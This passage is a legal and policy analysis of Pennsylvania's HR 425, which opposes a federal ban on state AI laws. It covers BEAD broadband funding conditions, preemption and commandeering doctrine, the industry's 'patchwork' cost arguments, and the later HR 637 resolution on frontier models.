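Non-deployment money can pay for things like cheaper internet plans, laptops and computer classes for adults, according to Technical.ly. Pennsylvania had hoped to use its share. The Pennsylvania Broadband Development Authority's *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Final Proposal* (2026) noted that NTIA might later allow "complementary initiatives". The surplus was then $350 million, and it grew as the state's planned spending on connections fell.

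Pennsylvania might also lose other discretionary grants, but nobody can yet quantify that risk. More than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year is discretionary. Most of those grants are probably safe, because Congress did not expect agencies to withhold them over AI laws.

### What happened to the money

NTIA missed its March 2026 deadline for the notice tying BEAD funds to AI laws. In June, Roth told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on it, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who was co-sponsoring a bill to repeal the order, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". It is unclear whether Commerce published its list of onerous laws, which was due the same day as the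 notice.

NTIA held back about $21 billion in leftover funds from all states, whether or not they regulated AI. On September 3 it announced that some of the money could go to a new round of construction in locations that earlier rounds had missed. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported no AI condition on this round, and NTIA left other uses of the money for later guidance. On September 30, the day the Pennsylvania House adopted HR 425, senators from both parties were still pressing for that guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). States received lists of possible locations for the new round in November and had about three months to settle challenges to them (Neenan, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026).

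There is no sign that by early December 2026 the government had denied BEAD money to any state because of an AI law. The delay still did states some harm, and because the threat remained, a legislator in Harrisburg could not know whether voting for an AI bill would put $450 million at risk.

In November, California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD money while promising to stand by its net neutrality laws, which require internet providers to treat all online traffic equally. The program's terms forbid such laws, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026). Pennsylvania could try the same approach if NTIA ever attached a condition about AI laws to the money, but it would risk a lawsuit or a demand for repayment.

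Pennsylvania's legislators kept working on AI bills after the order. Five days after Trump signed it, Ciresi's committee held a three-hour hearing on HB 1925, where the state's insurance commissioner and two lawyers from the attorney general's office testified. The state Senate passed SB 1090 in March 2026, less than a week after the deadline for the list of onerous laws. But neither bill became law that session, so Pennsylvania never had to choose between enforcing one and keeping its claim to the broadband money.

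## State sovereignty and the power of Congress

Trump could not cancel a Pennsylvania law by executive order, but Congress can often do so by passing a statute. HR 425's sponsors object partly in constitutional terms. In the text that the Pennsylvania General Assembly printed, they affirm a "sovereign right" to legislate on AI and claim that federal preemption violates "cooperative federalism". Their statements suggest this argument:

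1. States have a general power to protect their residents.
2. The harms of AI fall within that power.
3. A federal ban on state AI laws would therefore exceed the authority of Congress.

The sponsors never state the conclusion this bluntly, and HR 425 does not call a moratorium unconstitutional. Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow, because Congress may have power over the same harms. To support the conclusion, the sponsors would also have to show that AI is outside Congress's power, or that a moratorium would use that power in a way the Constitution forbids.

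### The power to protect residents

A state's general power to govern, known as its "police power", covers laws on health, safety and welfare, from speed limits to rules for insurers. The federal government has no such general power, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains. Congress can pass a law only if a clause in the US Constitution authorizes it, while a state legislature does not need that authorization. The Tenth Amendment confirms this division of power.

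State sovereignty is an established principle of constitutional law. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court described a system of "dual sovereignty", in which the Constitution limited the states' sovereign powers but did not abolish them.

Most of the harms in HR 425 fall easily within the states' police power. States punished fraud and sexual exploitation long before AI. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that Judge Donovan Frank described Minnesota's nudification ban as "aimed at protecting the public from the undisputed harm" of the technology. Even xAI, which was trying to block the ban, did not dispute that Minnesota had an interest in limiting nudified images.

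Clause 2 of HR 425 also defends local AI rules, but cities have no sovereignty. Philadelphia can regulate rent-setting software only because Pennsylvania lets it make local laws, and the General Assembly could take that power away.

### Congress's power over the same subject

The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States", and courts have read it broadly. *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, an article from Vanderbilt Law School, cites *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban growing marijuana at home for medical use, although California allowed it and the plants never left the state. AI is a much easier case, since a company may train a chatbot in one state, run it on servers in another and sell it in all 50. Just Security's essay *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) calls the 2025 ban probably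 unconstitutional but concedes that Congress "clearly has the power to regulate AI".

The Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", though it gives Congress no extra power. Pennsylvania and Congress can both have authority over AI, but when their laws conflict, judges must apply the federal law if it is valid.

Ohio's resolution disputes this conclusion on the ground that the Constitution does not "explicitly" delegate power over AI to the federal government. But Congress has regulated aircraft for a century, and the Constitution does not mention them either. HR 425 wisely omits this argument.

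### Express, field and conflict preemption

Congress can displace state law in three ways. One is express preemption, in which Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. For example, when Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, it barred states from enforcing laws "relating to rates, routes, or services" of airlines. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this clause stopped states from using their general consumer protection laws to regulate fare advertising.

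Field preemption occurs when federal rules on a subject are so complete that they leave no room for state rules. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court held that Congress had occupied the field of registering immigrants, so Arizona could not add its own registration rules, even ones that matched the federal rules.

Conflict preemption applies when a state law clashes with a federal one. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), for example, a state's injury law effectively required a generic drug maker to add stronger warnings to its label, but federal law forbids makers of generic drugs to change their approved labels. The company could not obey both, so the Court set aside the state duty. A state law can also be preempted if it obstructs Congress's goals, even when a company could obey both laws.

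A moratorium would be an attempt at express preemption. Supporters need an express clause because few federal AI rules exist that could occupy the field or conflict with state laws.

When a federal statute is unclear, courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' police power unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Pennsylvania could have used this presumption to argue that the 2025 ban did not cover its ordinary fraud laws. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and suggested in 2016 that it does not apply to express preemption clauses. Lower courts have since disagreed on that point. The presumption only helps judges decide what Congress meant, so it could not save a law that Congress had clearly displaced.

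### The rule against commandeering

Under the Constitution, Congress can regulate people and companies, but it cannot order a state government to regulate them on its behalf. Lawyers call such an order commandeering.

The Supreme Court developed this rule in two cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992), it struck down a provision that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it ruled that Congress could not make local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

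*Murphy* extended the rule, which had covered federal orders requiring states to act, to orders forbidding them to act. Congress had made it unlawful for most states to "authorize" betting on sports, but had not made such betting a federal crime. New Jersey wanted to allow it at casinos and racetracks. After losing in court over a 2012 law, the state repealed parts of its ban in 2014. Sports leagues sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court sided with New Jersey. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that it was "as if federal officers were installed in state legislative chambers" to stop lawmakers from voting.

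Congress could have banned sports betting itself and paid to enforce the ban, but it could not make New Jersey keep a state ban it no longer wanted. Alito gave three reasons for the rule: dividing power protects individual liberty, voters should know which government to blame for a law, and Congress should not be able to pass the cost of its policies on to the states.

Ordinary preemption clauses can also sound like orders to states. Congress told states not to "enact or enforce" certain airline laws, and nobody in *Murphy* thought that was unconstitutional. Alito looked at the effect of a clause instead of its phrasing. To preempt state law, a provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and it must be best read as regulating private actors. The airline clause passes because it gives airlines a federal right to do business free of certain state rules. The betting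 law gave casinos no right to take bets, and the provision at issue placed no federal restriction on them either.

### A moratorium with no federal rules

The House's 2025 ban falls between these two examples. It would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws, much as the airline clause barred them from enforcing state airline laws, but Congress would not have replaced the AI laws with federal rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), much of the confusion in the moratorium debate comes from this lack of a federal replacement.

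The *Just Security* essay argues that the ban was not a close case because its text did not purport to regulate private conduct and no federal framework governed private AI development. On this view, the airline clause was valid because it belonged to a comprehensive federal system for airlines. The essay also argues that a federal right must be more than a side effect of a ban on state action. Otherwise, Congress could relabel any command to a state as a right for somebody, and the rule against commandeering would have no effect.

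Opponents raise a similar doubt about the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the precedent that the moratorium's supporters favor. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional* notes that some scholars think *Murphy* would invalidate even a narrow ban on internet taxes, and argues that a far broader ban on AI laws is harder to defend.

In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs, then a Yale law student, argues that a moratorium would be constitutional but calls broad preemption without a federal standard a bad idea. Riggs notes that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lacking a robust enough federal regulatory scheme. Congress can also create rights without such a scheme, as it did in the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts.

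Riggs also argues that the presence of federal regulation is the wrong test for whether a law unconstitutionally commands the states. When the Court decided *Printz*, Congress heavily regulated gun sales, but that did not excuse its orders to local police. Adding rules for companies does not cure an unconstitutional command to a state, and removing such rules from around a valid preemption clause should not turn the clause into a command.

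Riggs then reads a moratorium as giving people a right "not to be subject to" a certain kind of state law. One objection is that a freeze on new laws would leave different rules in different states. If California banned students from using AI to write essays before the freeze and Montana tried to do so afterward, the freeze would block only Montana's ban, and it is hard to call that a national right to do anything. Riggs replies that preemption clauses often target a type of law instead of a type of conduct. The 2025 House ban largely avoided the problem because it would have stopped enforcement of both old and new AI laws.

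Riggs has the better argument. If the 2025 ban had become law, and Pennsylvania had later enacted HB 2006 and fined a chatbot company under it, the company could have asked a judge to block the fine. The betting law gave New Jersey casinos no such private benefit, since it was meant to keep them under a state prohibition. This difference also answers the worry that the rule against commandeering would become meaningless. Congress could only free private parties from state restrictions, and still could not order states to pass restrictions or keep them in place.

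Because the House ban covered only enforcement, it was also less like the order in *Murphy* than a ban on enacting laws would be.

Alito's reasons for the rule partly support the states. A family harmed by an unregulated chatbot might blame Pennsylvania's legislature for failing to act, even though Congress had barred it from acting. But a moratorium would not make a state pay for a federal program, and it is not obvious that freeing a company from state rules threatens anyone's liberty in the sense Alito meant.

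A court would probably have upheld the 2025 ban, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on a ban this broad accompanied by so little federal law. The airline case is an imperfect match because Alito described the airlines' freedom as subject to "certain (federal) constraints", while AI companies would mostly have faced general federal laws, such as those against deception and discrimination.

Even if a court had struck down the moratorium as a command to states, the states' victory might not have lasted. Riggs suggests that Congress could instead write a moratorium that grants everyone immunity from liability under certain state AI laws. The court would find it much harder to object to that version.

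Other federal proposals raise less doubt. The FRONTIER Act would impose federal duties on AI developers and displace state duties on the same subjects, which is ordinary preemption. The Senate's 2025 version relied on broadband money, so its validity would have depended mainly on what conditions Congress may attach to grants.

### The claim that states are already overstepping

Opponents of state AI laws also argue that it is the states that are exceeding their constitutional powers. They rely on the dormant commerce clause, the implied limit on state interference with interstate commerce. *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote for an industry group, sets out the doctrine. It is dated nine days before Trump signed the executive order.

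The main obstacle to this argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. All nine justices rejected the pork producers' theory that the law was almost automatically invalid because of its effects in other states. The majority noted that nearly every state law has some effect beyond the state's borders.

The justices disagreed about the producers' other argument, that the law's costs to commerce outweighed its benefits to Californians. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on commerce, and six thought judges could weigh such a burden against a law's local benefits. California won because only four justices held both views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted that there was a burden but thought judges could not weigh it against a moral benefit. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena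 Kagan thought judges could do so but saw no substantial burden.

The balancing test therefore survives, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to laws that do not discriminate against interstate commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concluded that challengers would need to allege discrimination before a court would weigh costs and benefits. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, argues that courts can still strike down some laws that do not discriminate. Even if the essay is right, a company challenging SB 1090 would have to persuade judges to weigh its compliance costs against the safety of children, the kind of comparison Barrett thought impossible.

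*Ross* left open what happens when states impose conflicting requirements. This is the most promising part of the patchwork argument, but state laws conflict only if one requires what another prohibits. If Pennsylvania requires a chatbot to remind users every hour that it is not human and New Jersey requires a reminder every three hours, hourly reminders satisfy both.

Companies can sometimes comply with conflicting state laws by treating customers in each state differently. According to *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. A chatbot company that can do this could apply Pennsylvania's safeguards only in Pennsylvania, but training a separate AI model for each state would be harder. The commerce argument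 is therefore stronger against rules on how companies develop AI than against rules on how people use it, and most of Pennsylvania's bills regulate use.

Litigation suggests that the Commerce Clause argument is not strong. xAI included a Commerce Clause claim in its suit against Colorado, as Cooper and colleagues noted, but Colorado replaced the law before a court decided the issue. When xAI sued Minnesota three months later, it relied only on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch.

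*The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, proposes a broader theory. Frazier argues that state laws violate "the spirit of the Constitution" if they close off national markets, set differing rules on subjects that need a uniform one, or impede sustained federal initiatives. He finds this principle in more than a century of Supreme Court decisions but acknowledges that it "has operated without a name". A judge using the principle against an AI law would have to explain why it should prevail over the Court's call in *Ross* for "extreme caution".

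*Ross* helps states such as Pennsylvania defend their AI laws in court, but it would not protect those laws from a moratorium enacted by Congress. The Court upheld California's law partly because Congress had not displaced it, and it stressed that Congress has considerable power to regulate interstate commerce and preempt state laws.

### Cooperative federalism

Under cooperative federalism, Congress sets national goals or minimum rules and gives the states a role in carrying them out. The Supreme Court considered an example in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Congress had set standards for surface coal mining and let each state either run its own program under those standards or leave the job to federal regulators. The Court found no commandeering, because a state that chose not to run a program did not have to do or spend anything.

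A state that declined also lost control of the subject. The Court added in *Hodel* that Congress could have prohibited state regulation of surface mining altogether. Congress is thus free to choose whether to use cooperative federalism, and a court would not strike down a statute for not using it.

The *Just Security* essay suggests federal baseline standards for AI that leave states room to experiment, and notes that Congress has used similar designs in environmental law and health care. This approach would fit clause 4 of HR 425, which calls for federal rules that respect state authority. But it would mean more federal involvement than Pennsylvania had in 2026, since Congress would have to write the baseline and might require state programs to meet it.

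### How much of the resolution is law

The General Assembly has a legal "sovereign right" to legislate on AI, within limits. Pennsylvania needs nobody's permission to pass an AI statute, but the statute must comply with the Constitution and gives way to valid federal law. The sponsors go further in their last recital, writing that states "must maintain" this right. That is a political opinion if they mean that Congress should leave AI to the states. If they mean that Congress may not displace state AI laws, they are wrong about ordinary preemption, in which Congress sets federal rules that override state law. Whether Congress may ban state AI laws without setting federal rules is an open question.

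The "constitutional responsibility" in clause 1 is also mostly a political duty. The Tenth Amendment leaves power with the states but does not require them to use it, and a court is unlikely to order the General Assembly to pass an AI law.

The recital about "unprecedented Federal preemption" is misleading as legal history. The Congressional Research Service's primer calls preemption "a ubiquitous feature of the modern regulatory state". The sponsors would have made a stronger case by writing that a ten-year ban covering so many subjects, with no federal rules to replace the state laws, would be highly unusual. Their claim that preemption violates cooperative federalism is a policy argument phrased as a legal one.

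The sponsors did not use the best constitutional argument against the 2025 ban, the rule against commandeering. The omission did little harm to their case, since members of Congress can reject a moratorium for any reason, whether or not a court would have upheld it.

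## One national rule or many state rules

Congress probably has the power to override most state AI laws, so the dispute over HR 425 is mainly about whether it should. Riggleman, the Pennsylvania Chamber's director of government affairs, argued for national rules in a short memo to the House committee on April 29, 2026, the day it voted.

In the memo, Riggleman accepted that "oversight of AI is important" but argued that it should not happen at the state level. Because AI operates across state borders, Riggleman argued, 50 sets of rules would bring employers unnecessary costs and legal uncertainty, slow innovation, and discourage investment. Small and mid-sized businesses would suffer most from the costs and uncertainty. Riggleman concluded that a uniform federal framework would protect consumers and give businesses certainty.

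Riggleman did not defend a moratorium. The main request in HR 425 is that Congress not ban state AI laws. The Chamber wanted national standards, which Congress had not written. A legislator could accept the Chamber's whole argument and still vote for HR 425, because a ban with no federal rules would not create standards. The Chamber could answer that state laws are hard to remove once agencies and companies have adapted to them, so Congress should keep the option of a moratorium. That worry is reasonable, but it is a much weaker argument than the one for uniform rules.

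### Does it matter that AI crosses state borders?

States already regulate many things that cross state borders, as most AI products do. National companies sell car and health insurance, for example, but Congress confirmed in 1945 that states would regulate the insurance business. Insurers have dealt with a separate regulator in each state ever since, and the market has survived, though they often complain about the arrangement.

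It matters more whether a company can follow one state's rule without changing what it does elsewhere than whether its product crosses state lines. Suppose a hospital in Erie buys diagnostic software from a California company. A Pennsylvania law requiring a doctor to review the software's conclusions applies to the hospital, which treats its patients in Pennsylvania and so has only one state's rule to follow. If Pennsylvania instead required the California company to train its AI model differently, the company would have to make a separate model for Pennsylvania or change the one it sells everywhere.

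The Chamber's point about borders, like the commerce clause argument, is therefore much stronger for companies that build AI than for companies that use it, which presumably include most of the Chamber's members.

### How much do different laws cost?

Riggleman gave no estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws. The PA Chamber was more specific about HB 95, the bill on AI in advertising, warning that businesses would need additional "review, disclosure, and recordkeeping processes".

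Most of these costs would come with any rule, since a federal law with the same requirements would also make businesses review their ads, label them and keep records. The argument for uniformity depends on the extra cost of following several different rules, such as paying lawyers to compare them or producing a separate ad for each state. The Chamber's bulletin doesn't separate this extra cost from the cost of having a rule at all. A business that mainly wants less regulation will find the argument for uniformity useful, but it would be disappointed by a strict national law.

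Counts of state bills are also a poor measure of this extra cost. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, but only 38 states adopted any measures, around 100 in total. Many of those measures would not conflict. For example, a company can obey every state's ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material by not making or distributing any. Some counts also include resolutions such as HR 425, which imposes no duties on businesses.

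Riggleman's "50 different regulatory frameworks" are therefore a worst case, though states do continue to pass broad AI laws. Two days after the Pennsylvania committee voted on HR 425, Connecticut's House gave final approval to a comprehensive AI bill by 131 votes to 17 (CT Mirror, 2026). The state Senate had passed it 32 to 4. Many members asked during the three-hour debate how the bill would affect businesses, so legislators had heard concerns like the Chamber's, and most still voted for the bill.

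In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that 50 separate state privacy laws would cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year because of laws in states other than their own. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of that. The estimate is relevant to the patchwork argument because it is meant to measure the cost of other states' laws. But it assumes that every state passes a law. Seven years after California passed the first comprehensive privacy law in 2018, only 19 states had one, and most had followed a model close to Virginia's.

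Privacy laws also cover almost any company that holds a lot of customer data, while many AI laws cover a single use, such as companion chatbots. The figure is better evidence that a patchwork of state laws can be expensive than of how much the state AI laws cost.

### What happened with data breach laws

States have had data breach laws for longer. California's took effect in 2003 and required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Other states copied the idea, and by 2018 all 50 had one. Congress still has not passed a general national breach law.

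Many of the differences between these laws are easy to handle. Florida and Colorado normally give companies 30 days to notify people, while Pennsylvania requires notice "without unreasonable delay". A company that notifies everyone promptly, and always within 30 days, should satisfy all three.

State laws on data breach notices conflict on at least one point. California requires the notice to include a general description of the breach, while Massachusetts forbids companies to describe the nature of the breach in the notice they send to residents. A company that loses the data of customers in both states therefore has to write two letters. This is irritating and a little expensive, but companies manage it because they know where their customers live.

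The differences between states also helped researchers find out whether breach disclosure laws worked. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared reports of identity theft from 2002 to 2009 across states that had adopted the laws at different times. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. If Congress had imposed one law on every state on the same day, it would have been much harder to separate the law's effect from other changes that year.

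This gives some support to the claim in Ohio's similar resolution that the states are "laboratories of democracy". But an experiment is useful only if somebody studies the results and other governments act on them. Congress has had more than 20 years of state breach laws to learn from and has never passed a national one.

### Do small firms suffer most?

The Chamber is probably right that compliance costs more per worker at small firms, since a company with ten employees may need almost the same legal advice as one with 1,000. In 2019, economists working for California's attorney general estimated that the state's privacy law would initially cost a firm with fewer than 20 employees about $50,000 and a firm with more than 500 employees about $2 million. That comes to $5,000 per worker at a firm of ten and $1,000 at a firm of 2,000.

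But this was the cost of one state's law, and a national law would create the same problem for small firms. Legislators can deal with the problem by exempting those firms. California's privacy law originally covered only businesses that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, handled a large amount of personal data, or made most of their money by selling it. Congress or the General Assembly could write a similar exemption into an AI law.

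Many small firms also operate in only one state. A restaurant in Altoona that uses AI to write its menu has no reason to study New Jersey law. The patchwork of state laws mostly hurts small firms that sell across the country, such as online shops and software start-ups. Start-ups are most at risk because they may need customers in many states before they can afford a lawyer.

### A store that advertises in three states

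Suppose a furniture store near Philadelphia advertises in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. It uses AI to create pictures of its sofas in living rooms, and sometimes adds an AI-generated family. Suppose also that Pennsylvania requires a visible label on any ad with AI-generated images, and the other two states have their own rules. The table shows some ways these invented rules might differ.

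| Difference between the states | Can one ad comply in all three? |
|---|---|
| New Jersey requires larger letters than Pennsylvania | Yes, with the larger letters |
| Delaware requires a label only if the ad shows AI-generated people | Yes, if the store labels every AI image |
| Each state requires its own exact wording | Yes, if the ad carries all three labels |
| New Jersey requires the label to name the AI tool, and Delaware forbids this | No |

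In the first two cases, the store can solve the problem by designing one label that meets the strictest rule and using it everywhere. It loses a little space in its ads, and some customers in Delaware see a label that their state does not require.

When each state requires different wording, no single rule is the strictest, so the store has to combine the labels. Three labels might fit on a web page, but they would look absurd on a small phone ad. With 20 such states, combining labels would fail in practice, even though no state had forbidden what another required.

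In the last case, the store needs separate ads. This is fairly easy online or by mail, where it can choose which version each customer gets. It is much harder on television, because Philadelphia stations broadcast to parts of all three states. The store could comply everywhere by using ordinary photographs, but then the conflicting rules would have led it to give up AI, which is one of the outcomes the Chamber fears.

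Even identical rules could cause trouble if courts interpreted them differently. The Pennsylvania House Democratic Caucus says HB 95 would cover ads "generated or substantially modified by AI". If a store used AI to remove an electrical cord from a photograph, a New Jersey judge might consider that a substantial change while a Pennsylvania judge might not. A cautious store would label every ad it had edited, and customers would soon learn to ignore the labels.

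Following the strictest rule everywhere also creates a political problem. If the store follows New Jersey's law in every state, customers in Pennsylvania see ads designed to satisfy a legislature they did not elect. Supporters of state regulation rarely dwell on how a large state can influence the whole country this way, even though that influence fits badly with HR 425's claim that local values should count.

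The example gives the Chamber a better argument for coordination than for a ban. States could agree on a standard label, or Congress could require one and leave the rest of advertising law alone. A ban without federal rules would also end the conflict, but only by letting the store use no label.

### Would a federal framework protect people better?

A good national law would have a large advantage over state laws because it would protect people in states that pass none of their own. But the Chamber did not specify what the national rules should require. Whether they would protect Pennsylvanians better than state laws depends on what they require and whether Congress passes them.

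The supporters first reply that states act sooner. Haddock's complaint, reported by the Altoona Mirror, that Congress had not taken up AI legislation was an overstatement. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Pennsylvania's Act 125 had covered many of the same images almost seven months earlier, so the state was faster, but not by much.

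Congress has been far slower on broader rules. By mid-September 2026, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but no general federal framework had become law. On September 16, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act immediately (Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

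Pennsylvania has not moved quickly either. Its main bills on chatbots, health insurance and advertising all appear to have lapsed at the end of November. In October, The Express' *As Pennsylvania's legislature wraps up its session* (2026) reported that a long list of proposals on many subjects was likely to fail despite bipartisan support and strong public interest. States as a group move sooner than Congress because only one of the 50 has to go first, but residents of a slow state may wait as long for their own legislature as for Congress.

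The argument that needs differ from state to state is convincing for some subjects and not for others. An AI-generated fake nude harms a teenager in Scranton as much as one in Seattle. But states have different institutions, and AI rules often have to fit them. HB 2474, Nikki Rivera's bill on reporting AI-generated sexual images of children, became law as Act 87 on October 22, 2026. It amends Pennsylvania's child protection statute, which assigns duties to particular people in the state. Congress could set a national goal for such reporting, but it would be poorly suited to writing that amendment.

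States also disagree about values, especially about how far companies must go to prevent unintended discrimination. Colorado passed a demanding law on this but replaced it before it took effect. If Congress had adopted the first version, its mistakes would have applied nationwide along with its protections, and correcting them would have taken another act of Congress.

Finally, the supporters reply that banning state laws without setting federal rules leaves a gap. This is their best argument against the 2025 moratorium, and the Chamber's memo contains no answer to it. Groups that opposed the moratorium also wanted Congress to act, writing that Americans deserve "both meaningful federal protections and the ability of their states to lead", as WITF quoted them. But the argument is much weaker once Congress offers serious rules in exchange for preemption. The supporters then have to show that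 state laws would improve on the federal rules or usefully add to them.

Public opinion does not settle the choice between national and state rules. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That is strong support for regulation, but people could give that answer whether they wanted Congress or the states to write the rules. Polls on preemption itself need careful reading because the wording can suggest an answer. For the same bill, a pollster could ask "Should companies face 50 conflicting laws?" or "Should Congress stop your state from protecting children?"

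### HR 637 and frontier models

Two weeks after the House adopted HR 425, Ciresi's committee approved another appeal to Congress, HR 637, which would have urged legislation to regulate frontier models. Judging by its number, its sponsors probably introduced it at the end of September, within a day or two of the vote on HR 425.

In September, AI companies were giving increasingly urgent warnings about the harm their technology could do, while Trump led the opposition to recent calls for action, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Congress not rushing AI regulation* (2026). That made it a sensible time to appeal to Congress, which was a natural choice because Pennsylvania's legislature has no obvious way to deal with many of the dangers of the most powerful models.

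The committee reported HR 637 on October 15, but the full House apparently never voted on it, and it lapsed when the session ended on November 30. The House did vote on other resolutions, and in November it adopted one of Haddock's, which designated December 19 as Wreaths Across America Day, by 203 to 0. HR 637 was probably more controversial, and the House also had many bills to finish.

The committee had asked Congress for federal AI rules before. In April 2025, at its first official voting meeting, it unanimously approved HR 81, Representative Kristine Howard's resolution seeking to protect creative workers from displacement by AI, according to MyChesCo's *PA House Committee Advances Resolution to Address AI Impact on Creative Workers*. Open States' *HR 81* (2025) shows that the resolution concerned two sections of federal copyright law, on what copyright protects and when people may use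 protected work without permission. The House later tabled the resolution.

It made sense to appeal to Congress on copyright, because federal law governs almost all of it. The unanimous vote is also a sign that Republicans on the committee did not object to advising Congress on AI; their objection to HR 425 was more specific. Yet of these three appeals, the House adopted only the one that divided the committee along party lines.

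### Does HR 637 contradict HR 425?

In HR 425, the House asks Congress not to stop states from regulating AI, and HR 637 would have asked Congress to regulate some AI itself. The two requests conflict only if federal regulation has to replace state regulation. Congress could meet both requests by setting minimum federal standards that states may exceed.

A federal ceiling is a harder case. The title of HR 637 does not indicate whether federal rules should displace state ones. The FRONTIER Act would fit that title, but it would fit HR 425 less well because it would take some power over frontier models away from the states. Still, a legislator who cared mainly about chatbots, hiring and health insurance could support both resolutions and the FRONTIER Act.

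Such a legislator would still have to explain the complaint in HR 425 about a "one-size-fits-all national approach". The best explanation is that the complaint makes sense for some harms and not for others. Communities may reasonably disagree about how a school should use AI. It is hard to see why they would need different rules on whether an AI model may help someone make a biological weapon. Local views could reasonably differ on nearly all the harms listed in HR 425, but not on many of the harms that frontier models raise.

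Day's argument that the federal government should act first also looks stronger in this light. It is close to the request in HR 637 when applied to frontier models, but it is less persuasive for an insurer's use of software in Pennsylvania, since the state already regulates the insurer.

### Rules for building AI and rules for using it

There are good reasons to give Congress the main role in regulating how companies build frontier models. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's training rule can become a national rule. The dangers also cross state lines. If a model made in California helps a criminal attack a power grid, the damage could be in Pennsylvania, whose voters had no say in California's rules. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and classified information that no state can match.

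Rules for using AI are better suited to the states. Pennsylvania licenses doctors, oversees insurers and runs public schools, and its officials already investigate complaints about them. A rule on AI in any of these areas would mostly add to an existing system. Congress could write such rules, but federal officials would often have to rely on state agencies to carry them out, and Congress cannot simply order those agencies to help.

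This division weakens the Chamber's argument, because its two main points apply to different companies. Uniformity matters most for building frontier models, but the few companies that build them are very large and can afford to comply with several state laws. Small firms mostly use AI rather than build it, and the case for uniform rules on use is weaker. Software start-ups that adapt a model and sell it nationally are an exception, and they deserve more attention than either side gave them.

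The line between building and using is not always clear. For example, a company may have to retrain its model to make a companion chatbot respond safely when a child mentions suicide. Some legislators also combine the two kinds of rules in one bill. A 2026 Connecticut bill would have required frontier developers to adopt internal processes for their models and would have required subscription AI services to make disclosures to consumers, according to LegiPlex's *Connecticut 2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026).

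One workable test is what a company would have to change to comply. If it could add a warning, a human review or a setting that applies only in Pennsylvania, the state can regulate without deciding for other states. If it would have to change the underlying model for the whole country, the case for a federal rule is much stronger. Under this test, most of HB 95 and HB 1925 would belong to the state, and most of the rules HR 637 seems to have wanted would belong to Congress. The chatbot bills would fall in between.

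The test does not justify removing state rules on frontier models before federal ones exist. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws, which may also protect Pennsylvanians because companies often follow the same safety practices everywhere. One national rule would probably be better than three state ones, but the state rules are better than none, and Congress had still not passed a replacement in early December 2026.
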